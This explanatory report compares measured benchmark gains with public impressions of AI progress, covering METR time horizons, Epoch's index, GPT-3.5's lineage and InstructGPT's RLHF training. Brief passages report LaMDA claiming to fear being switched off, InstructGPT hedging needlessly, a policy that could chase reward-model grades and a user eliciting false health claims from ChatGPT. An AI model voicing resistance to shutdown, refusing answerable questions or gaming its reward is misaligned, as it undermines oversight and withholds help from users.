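# Perceived jumps in AI capability and measured benchmark change, from ChatGPT onward

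## What counts as a jump, and how scores and impressions record it

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By some estimates it grew faster than any earlier internet service and had 100 million users in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Many people took it for a sudden leap in what computers could do, but OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that on standard tests the raw capabilities of ChatGPT and its predecessors "don't actually differ substantially", and that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. ChatGPT therefore changed what millions of people believed about AI with little change in test scores, while some later models made large gains in scores that much of the public missed. Studying such cases requires a way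 to tell a leap in scores from ordinary progress, and some evidence about impressions that is more reliable than memory.

### How tests track progress over years

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It writes answers, essays or computer code by repeating that step. The same model can do well or badly depending on the wording of the prompt, which is the text the user types in, so researchers compare models by giving them all the same questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of 164 short programming problems, which a computer scores by running the model's code.

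A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. It recorded that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had scored 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval, respectively. The same gain in percentage points also removes a larger share of a model's errors when its starting score is higher. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them.

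To follow models for longer than any one test lasts, Epoch AI joins tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The joining works through models that took several of the same tests. If one model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, the new one is harder, and Epoch AI can then place a later model that has taken only the new one. The formula resembles those that examiners use for school tests:

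expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores climb when capability is near difficulty. Epoch AI estimates the values that best fit all the results at once. Under this formula, the same gain in capability raises the score less as a benchmark saturates. With a = 1, a model that moves from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it goes from 27% to 73%. The same two-unit gain, from three units above to five, takes it from 95% to 99%.

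Epoch AI set the index's scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A ten-point gain represents the same advance anywhere on the scale only if every benchmark follows a curve of the assumed shape, and nobody has an independent measure of capability to check this against. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models and spotting changes in the pace of progress than for measuring the exact distance between models. Epoch AI also warns that the index overrates models that developers tune to particular benchmarks, and that old values shift a little as new results come in.

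METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (METR calls it a "scaffold"), so the result depends on both the model and the harness.

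A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third and varied on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

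Those are hours of mostly self-contained work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, uses figures from OpenAI and Google and concludes that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks inside the companies of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Those times are 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation from the ECI implies. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's own correction for faulty tasks and tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, as a new hire would be, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four.

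### When a rise in scores is a jump

Scores nearly always rise, so a rise counts as a measured jump only if it is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same length of time. If the time horizon doubles every d months, for example, it should grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. METR's 2025 paper estimated d at about seven months since 2019.

GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3, and over that time the trend predicts that the length of tasks a model can do will grow by a factor of about 26. Epoch AI found a factor of 36. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 by 29 months, for which the trend predicts a factor of about 18, and Epoch AI found 25. Both models exceeded the trend by a factor of about 1.4. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so Epoch AI treats both models as consistent with the trend, and neither counts as a jump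 in this sense.

Whether a new model counts as a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. The seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to early 2025, and METR noted in its paper that growth might have sped up in 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reports in The Information that METR's latest update put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Suppose a new model has eight times the horizon of the best model a year earlier. The model is a large measured jump against the seven-month trend, which predicts growth by a factor of 3.3, but is slightly behind the 3.6-month trend, which predicts a factor of ten.

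Time horizon estimates are noisiest for the most capable models, which are the ones people most want measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, which had led the field two months before, and Lee thinks this result did much to spread the impression that progress was accelerating. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. That is enough to change the slope at the recent end of a trend line.

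*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger suite in January, it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, because including them would have required significant changes to the harness.

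### The traces of an impression

A perceived jump is a sudden change in how capable people think AI is. Nobody can observe it directly, so dating it requires evidence of what people did or said at the time.

Use is the most visible trace of a jump. User counts are available early, cover many people, and record behaviour, which is harder to fake than enthusiasm. But a free product with a good reputation will attract many users whether or not it is better than what came before, and the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023 is an outside estimate. Blind votes remove the influence of the name. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. These ratings measure the preferences of readers, who may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

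Opinion polls reach people who have never used the product, and repeating a question can show whether opinion has changed. But surveys taken months apart cannot show whether the change came from a release or from the news coverage around it. Share price changes can be dated exactly because investors react within minutes. However, prices reflect beliefs about profits, rivals and interest rates as well as capability, and they move only on what investors had not already expected. Forecasts are the most explicit of these records, since forecasters have to name a date or a probability and revise it in public, but there are few forecasters, and many of them study benchmarks professionally.

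Impressions therefore depend partly on scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes how researchers and Wall Street investors pore over METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. It also repeats the quip that the chart is holding up the global stock market, which it presents as perhaps a slight exaggeration. If shares rise after a new point appears on the chart, that is weak evidence that investors noticed anything in the model itself.

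People also differ in what they compare a new model with. Each person compares it with the last model they tried, which may be much older than the ones just before it on a benchmark trend. Someone who first used a language model in December 2022 saw several years of progress at once.

### Why a small change can feel like a large one

Scores can climb steadily while behaviour moves in steps, because a person with a task makes a yes-or-no decision: give it to the AI, or do it alone. A simple rule, which is this text's own illustration and not a published result, makes the step visible. Let p be the chance that the model succeeds, V the minutes that a success saves, e the minutes of effort in asking, and c the minutes of effort in checking the answer. Handing the task over pays when

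p × V > e + c

The usefulness threshold is the success rate above which a given person gains more than they lose by handing a task to an AI. In the rule, it equals (e + c) / V.

For a task with V = 30 and c = 10, a tool that takes 20 minutes to set up and instruct has a threshold of 30/30, or 100%, so even a model that never failed would only break even. If a chat window cuts those 20 minutes to one, the threshold falls to 11/30, about 37%. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the user goes from losing 12 minutes per task to gaining 7, although the model and its benchmark scores haven't changed.

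With V fixed at 30 minutes and e + c at 15 minutes, the threshold is p = 50%. A rise in p from 60% to 90% would make headlines if it happened on a benchmark. It raises the average saving from 3 minutes to 12, but it changes nobody's decision, because everyone with these values was already handing the task over. A rise from 45% to 55% adds only 3 minutes to the average saving, but everyone with these values switches to handing the task over, because an average loss of 1.5 minutes becomes a gain of 1.5 minutes.

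The effort involved differs from person to person, so thresholds vary, and a slow rise in p should take people past them a few at a time. For a whole public to cross in the same weeks, many thresholds have to lie close together, or something has to lower e for everybody at once, as a free web page can in a day. The rule leaves out the damage from errors that slip past the check. It also omits curiosity and fun, which surely brought in a good share of ChatGPT's first visitors.

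OpenAI has published estimates of p for its own agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This rise would have changed the habits of a researcher with a threshold of 37%, but not one with a threshold of 50%. Success also varied widely by task around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

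METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement for the same cost; below it, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and only the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had more than negligible horizons, the highest being $3,300. METR estimates that human work costs about $2,500 for each one-percent speedup, but says this figure is very uncertain.

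The threshold idea appeared earlier in One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 essay by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School. It starts from digital cameras, which stayed a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's and then took over the market within a couple of years. Mollick's best AI example is an interface feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, but its "artifacts", small programs that run beside the chat, won him over, although OpenAI had offered a more powerful tool for over a year. The evidence is one enthusiast's afternoon of experiments, and Mollick concedes that such crossings are hard to measure and often a matter of "experience and vibes". *November Inflection* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who likewise described the coding models of late 2025 as getting "incrementally better in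 a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

Mollick and Schulman disagree about ChatGPT. In an early article, Mollick wrote that it had crossed a threshold into usefulness, and he credited its answers, which he found much better than those of earlier versions. Schulman credited access and ease of use. In the rule, Mollick's explanation is a rise in p and Schulman's is mostly a fall in e, and a new user cannot tell the two apart. The explanations may overlap, because p depends on who is asking. Benchmark researchers prepare their prompts carefully, but ordinary users type plain requests, so a model that handles plain requests better will succeed more often for them even if its benchmark score does not change.

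## Language models of ChatGPT's level before ChatGPT, 2020 to November 2022

Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with models that OpenAI already sold. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, went further in the same MIT Technology Review interview, saying that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year. The API (application programming interface) is the paid service that software developers use to send text to OpenAI's models. If Leike is right, the public could in principle have been surprised in early 2022. Whether that was possible depends on which model ChatGPT came from, when that model went on sale and how well it scored.

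### From GPT-3 to text-davinci-003

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened a private test of the API on 11 June, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022). GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text, so a user who wanted an answer had to write the start of a document that the answer would naturally complete. Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to carry out requests, removed much of that work. OpenAI listed an "Instruct Series" among the API's improvements in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021) and released its InstructGPT models in January 2022.

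OpenAI released its next generation of models, text-davinci-002 for prose and code-davinci-002 for computer code, on 15 March 2022 (*Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*). OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* called them new versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its programming model, at the same price as before. The feature it advertised was their ability to revise a text or fill a gap in the middle of one. OpenAI did not tell the public until the end of November that these models belonged to a series called GPT-3.5, which Wiggers (2022), in *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, described as "previously-unannounced".

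A later version of OpenAI's list of the series, reproduced on scuttle.klotz.me, gives code-davinci-002 as the base model. OpenAI tuned it to follow instructions, producing text-davinci-002, and then improved that model to make text-davinci-003. The last entry, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, improves on text-davinci-003 for chat, and OpenAI began selling it in March 2023 as the ChatGPT model.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. According to Scale AI, a data company cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), OpenAI had trained the earlier text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on highly rated samples of model output. Scale AI says OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for text-davinci-003, which trains a model to give answers that a second model, fitted to human preferences,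 rates highly. In The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike says the resulting model scored higher on preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the base model.

Users could nonetheless see a difference. The Decoder asked both models which frameworks suited a web application and what their pros and cons were. The older model named three and said that each had its own pros and cons. The newer one gave a numbered list with the strengths and weaknesses of each framework. Wiggers reports that Scale AI found the newer model's answers to be about 65% longer for identical prompts. The longer answers may have contained more information or only looked more thorough, and these comparisons used a handful of examples that nobody scored blind.

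Leike's claim is right about the base model. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, and Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told MIT Technology Review that the same language model underlay InstructGPT. But "almost a year" is somewhat too long, since 15 March to 30 November is eight and a half months. Counting from January gives ten months, and MIT Technology Review does call the January InstructGPT a GPT-3.5 model, but Wiggers describes those models as based on GPT-3, and OpenAI's list contains nothing older than code-davinci-002.

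The claim that models of ChatGPT's level existed before ChatGPT is weaker for the tuned models that people used directly. A GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF had been on sale for only two days when ChatGPT launched. The conversational training data was newer still, and Fedus said it "had a big positive impact". In the summer of 2022, a customer could have bought access to a model with much the same knowledge and reasoning, though it would not have behaved in quite the same way.

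### Who could use them

Developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3 until November 2021. When OpenAI dropped the list, "tens of thousands" of developers were already using the service, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021). Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not use it, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported. In a June 2022 tweet quoted by Thompson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to reach a million signups. Signups include people who tried it once and left, so there were probably far fewer regular users.

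Customers could use the models without programming by typing a prompt into OpenAI's Playground website, though only developers had a reason to visit it. Price wasn't much of a barrier to occasional use. Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, notes that the ChatGPT model went on sale at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price, and Thompson gives the new price as $0.002 for about 750 words, so text-davinci-003 cost about two cents for the same amount of text. The largest GPT-3 model would have cost about six cents before a 66% price cut in September 2022.

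Researchers who wanted to run a model themselves had worse options. Meta's OPT-175B and the public research model BLOOM-176B were about the size of GPT-3, but Yang (2023), in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, judged that neither matched the results in the original GPT-3 paper. He suspected poorly filtered training data and unstable training runs. He counted GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as successes, but neither was available to download.

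### Other systems the public could have noticed

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, ran on OpenAI's Codex from 2021. OpenAI was testing its new text insertion feature in Copilot by March 2022, and the product went on general sale that June. Copilot brought a language model into programmers' daily work well before ChatGPT, but other people had no reason to use it.

Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it in-house. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, believed it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Lemoine had published a transcript in which LaMDA's replies included claims to have feelings and to fear being switched off, but outsiders couldn't try the model. Long conversations with a model tuned for dialogue had therefore given one professional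 the impression of a very large leap in AI capability before ChatGPT was released.

Character.AI is evidence that a free chat interface alone does not explain the reaction to ChatGPT. Two former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA founded it and opened it to the public as a free chat service in September 2022, but it drew nothing like the reaction ChatGPT did that December. One difference is that Character.AI offered conversation with invented or famous characters, whereas ChatGPT answered questions, drafted text and wrote code. Visitors to Character.AI therefore had less reason to compare it with their own work.

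Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, and reporters soon got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. BlenderBot 3 was built on OPT-175B, one of the models that Yang thought had fallen short of GPT-3, so its poor reception is weak evidence of how the public would have received a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November and withdrew it within three days, after users showed it inventing references and writing authoritative-sounding nonsense. The VentureBeat reporter who tried ChatGPT on its first day mentioned Galactica's antisemitic output and found that ChatGPT had safeguards, but also reported that a user had already got ChatGPT to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. ChatGPT could produce the same kind of falsehoods as Galactica, as OpenAI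 said in its launch post. But OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, while Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference does more damage.

### What the models scored

Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early comparison in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, running ChatGPT on 140 tasks and analysing 255,000 of its answers. They compared its results with other models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks and step-by-step procedures.

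The table gives the percentage of correct answers under several kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first shows some solved examples. On BIG-Bench Hard, the examples can show answers alone or, in chain-of-thought prompting, the reasoning that leads to each answer. The figures come from Laskar and colleagues, except Flan-PaLM's, which Google reported in October 2022.

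| Model | MMLU | Prompting on MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, answers only | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9 | five examples | – | – |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | – | – | 56.6 | 73.9 |
| text-davinci-002 (InstructGPT) | – | – | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5, as OpenAI reported it | 70.1 | three examples | – | – |
| ChatGPT | 67.0 | no examples | 51.6 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 68.9 | a few examples (the paper gives both three and five) | – | – |
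| PaLM | 69.3 | five examples | 52.3 | 65.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 75.2 | five examples, with reasoning and a vote over several answers | – | – |

The BIG-Bench Hard columns support Schulman most directly, because they compare ChatGPT with a model that OpenAI had been selling since March 2022. The two models' scores differ by 0.2 points with answer-only examples and by 1.4 points with chain of thought. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 had already gained 26 points over GPT-3, and ChatGPT did not improve on that.

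Differences of a few points on MMLU mean little. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models from various makers with standardised prompts, and some scores differed from the makers' own by as much as five points. They also cite a Google comparison in which Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with five ordinary examples. Flan-PaLM's lead of about five points over GPT-3.5 may therefore be partly due to its prompting method. Plain PaLM came within a point of GPT-3.5 without such a method. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, but the public couldn't use it.

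Another reason for caution about all these numbers is that, as Yang points out, it is hard to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or was trained on the test question.

### Where ChatGPT did worse

ChatGPT's average score on BIG-Bench Hard was nearly the same as text-davinci-002's because a large drop on language tasks offset a large gain on algorithmic tasks, which require following a procedure exactly. With answer-only examples, ChatGPT scored 37.1% on the language tasks, against 60.9% for text-davinci-002, and 61.6% on the algorithmic tasks, against 42.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting shrank both gaps to five points or less. OpenAI's further tuning had changed what the model was good at, or at least how well it did with answer-only examples.

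The base model, code-davinci-002, which few people outside the field had heard of, did better than either. It scored 73.9% with chain of thought, four points above ChatGPT. *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), a Chinese-language history of these models, suggests that code-davinci-002 may have been the strongest of the series even for ordinary language, ahead of both its instruction-tuned descendants.

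ChatGPT also trailed much smaller models that researchers had trained for one job. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests, Google's T5-11B nearly always beat ChatGPT after being trained on the tasks themselves. It scored 96.2% to ChatGPT's 71.2% on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Yang cites a paper that found the same for judging whether a text is positive or negative. ChatGPT looked unremarkable by this comparison, which was the field's usual standard of progress but a poor one for members of the public, who had no way to train T5-11B on their own problems.

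Results without examples in the prompt are closer to how the public used ChatGPT. On one SuperGLUE task, judging whether a passage commits its author to a given claim, PaLM scored 51.8% with no example and 83.9% with one, while ChatGPT scored 83.9% with none. This is the clearest case, and a single example made little difference to PaLM on most of the other tasks. Laskar and colleagues also found that ChatGPT beat PaLM on five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks for which both had scores without examples. ChatGPT did much worse on one, filling gaps in news stories, where it scored about 65% against PaLM's 93%.

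The name "ChatGPT" also covered more than one model. Laskar and colleagues first typed prompts into the website by hand, then switched to gpt-3.5-turbo when OpenAI put it on the API. They ran both versions on eleven tests on which larger models tend to do worse, for instance because the question redefines a mathematical symbol. Without chain of thought, the website version of 15 December 2022 scored nearly 25 points higher on average than gpt-3.5-turbo. With chain of thought, the gap was about three points. Scores that researchers took from the API in 2023 may therefore be too high or too low for the model that people used in the first weeks.

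Laskar and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not beat the best existing systems at summarising texts when scored by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. But the people they asked to compare the summaries preferred ChatGPT's.

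## Instruction tuning, 2022: easier to use, with little gain in scores

Ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI had already seen people prefer the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to carry out requests, although automatic scores had hardly changed. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API on 27 January 2022, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). An early version had been in beta on the API since January 2021, so some paying developers knew the difference that tuning made almost two years before ChatGPT brought it to the public.

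### Why a base model answers a question badly

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," it wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. On the web, a line like that prompt probably appears more often in a list of exercises than directly above an answer, so a longer list was a sensible continuation. In OpenAI's comparison, InstructGPT's reply to the same prompt began "People went to the moon". Jan Leike told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing what the user wants.

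GPT-3 often had the relevant knowledge before instruction tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. In the printed example, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none of them, but on repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time.

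Few-shot prompting works around the problem, because after several solved examples the most likely continuation is another answer. The effect can be large. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, note that on the SuperGLUE reading tests a GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when the smaller model was given a solved example and the larger was not.

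Writing a good prompt of this kind takes work. To give GPT-3 a fair chance against InstructGPT, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a request. That hour can be worthwhile for a company that will run the same prompt thousands of times, but for someone with one question, the effort (e in the usefulness threshold) would be far greater than anything the answer saved them.

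### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each in three stages.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on those answers. The roughly 13,000 training prompts came from OpenAI's customers and from the contractors. The task was still to predict the next word, but now in text where an answer always followed the request.

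The second stage produced a reward model, a separate model of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, its estimate of how much people would like the answer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Training then lowers this loss:

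loss(θ) = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred in a pair, and y_l is the other answer. The reward model, with parameters θ, gives each answer a score r_θ. E is the average over the contractors' comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and the fraction in front scales the loss by the number of pairs. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as Epoch AI's index. If the preferred answer scores two points above the other, σ is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If it scores two points below, σ is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13. Lowering the loss therefore moves the scores toward the order the contractors chose.

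The reward model predicted contractors' choices 72.4% of the time when it had trained on their rankings and 69.6% of the time when it had not. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model had little room to do better.

In the third stage the first-stage model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model graded them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model in small steps towards answers with higher grades. No person took part. A reward model only approximates people's taste, so a model that chased its grades without limit could drift towards answers that score well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

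objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β × log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × E[ log π_RL(z) ]

φ stands for the parameters of the model in training, which PPO adjusts to maximize the objective. The first average runs over customer prompts x and the answers y that the model writes to them. π_RL(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the first-stage model, respectively, give to answer y after prompt x. β sets the strength of the penalty, and was 0.02. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the answer loses 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points of reward. Contractors rated the results poorly when β was 0 and also when it was 2.

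In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ is the weight on continuing to predict such text well. Ouyang and colleagues trained one version with γ at zero and another, which they call InstructGPT, with γ at 27.8. OpenAI sold updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

### What the judges preferred

The main test used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground website for earlier InstructGPT models. None of those customers' prompts had been used in training. Contractors who had not written the prompts rated and ranked the answers. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answer to that of the same-size GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take three points. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the full-size GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

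GPT-3 did better when its prompts began with text that researchers had spent an hour searching for, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The better prompts cut InstructGPT's advantage from nearly six to one to about two and a half to one. A skilled user in 2021 could therefore have got a good part of the gain, though not all of it, by prompting GPT-3 well.

There are reasons to discount these figures. The contractors came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, usually only one of them judged each comparison, and the models had been trained to satisfy the same kind of preference that the contractors then expressed. Ouyang and colleagues checked the result with a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3,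 which should suit GPT-3 better. The result was similar, though the larger tuned models did slightly worse.

Some of the improvement went beyond style. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summaries, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the likely outcomes. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and the cannonball would bounce off. A reader would easily take InstructGPT for the more capable model, although the two had the same size and pretraining.

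### What happened to the scores

Reinforcement learning without the last term of the objective made the model worse on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models from Ouyang and colleagues. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and their scores measure word overlap with a reference answer. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a paragraph, and in RTE it judges whether a conclusion follows from a passage; both scores are the percentage of correct choices. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

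| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Tuned, no pretraining text mixed in | Tuned, pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | none | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | several | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | none | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | several | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | several | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | none | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
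| French to English | several | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE | none | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| RTE | several | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

OpenAI called these losses an "alignment tax". When the prompt contained examples, mixing in the pretraining text reversed most of the losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The mixing did not lower the contractors' ratings. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β instead, to as much as 100 times its normal value, but this never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

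RTE is the exception in the table, with a gain of 10 to 15 points. But it has only 277 questions, so 10 points is about 28 questions. Judged only by the other four tests, InstructGPT would have seemed at best level with GPT-3.

### Tests that supply the examples

In 2022, researchers usually compared large language models on few-shot benchmarks, which are badly suited to detecting improvements from instruction tuning. The examples in the prompt show an untuned model what to do, which is much of what instruction tuning teaches.

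The clearest evidence comes from Google. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a base model of 137 billion parameters on 62 public datasets that they had rewritten as plain instructions, and called the result FLAN. To test it on a new type of task, such as translation, they trained a separate copy without any datasets of that type.

Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat GPT-3 with examples on 10. These counts somewhat favor FLAN, because they use the instruction wording that scored best on a development set and because GPT-3 is a different base model. A comparison with FLAN's own base model is fairer. On a further group of tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, FLAN without examples generally matched or beat its base model with examples, so instruction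 tuning had roughly replaced the examples.

Instruction tuning did little on tests that already looked like ordinary text to be continued. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that required finishing a sentence or a paragraph. Tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without the written instructions, the results were much worse, so the extra training on tasks cannot by itself explain the gain.

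The InstructGPT scores fit this account less well. If the examples in the prompt were hiding the gain, removing them should have improved InstructGPT's results relative to GPT-3's. Instead, it did worse relative to GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. On DROP, it trailed GPT-3 by 2 points with examples and by 12 without.

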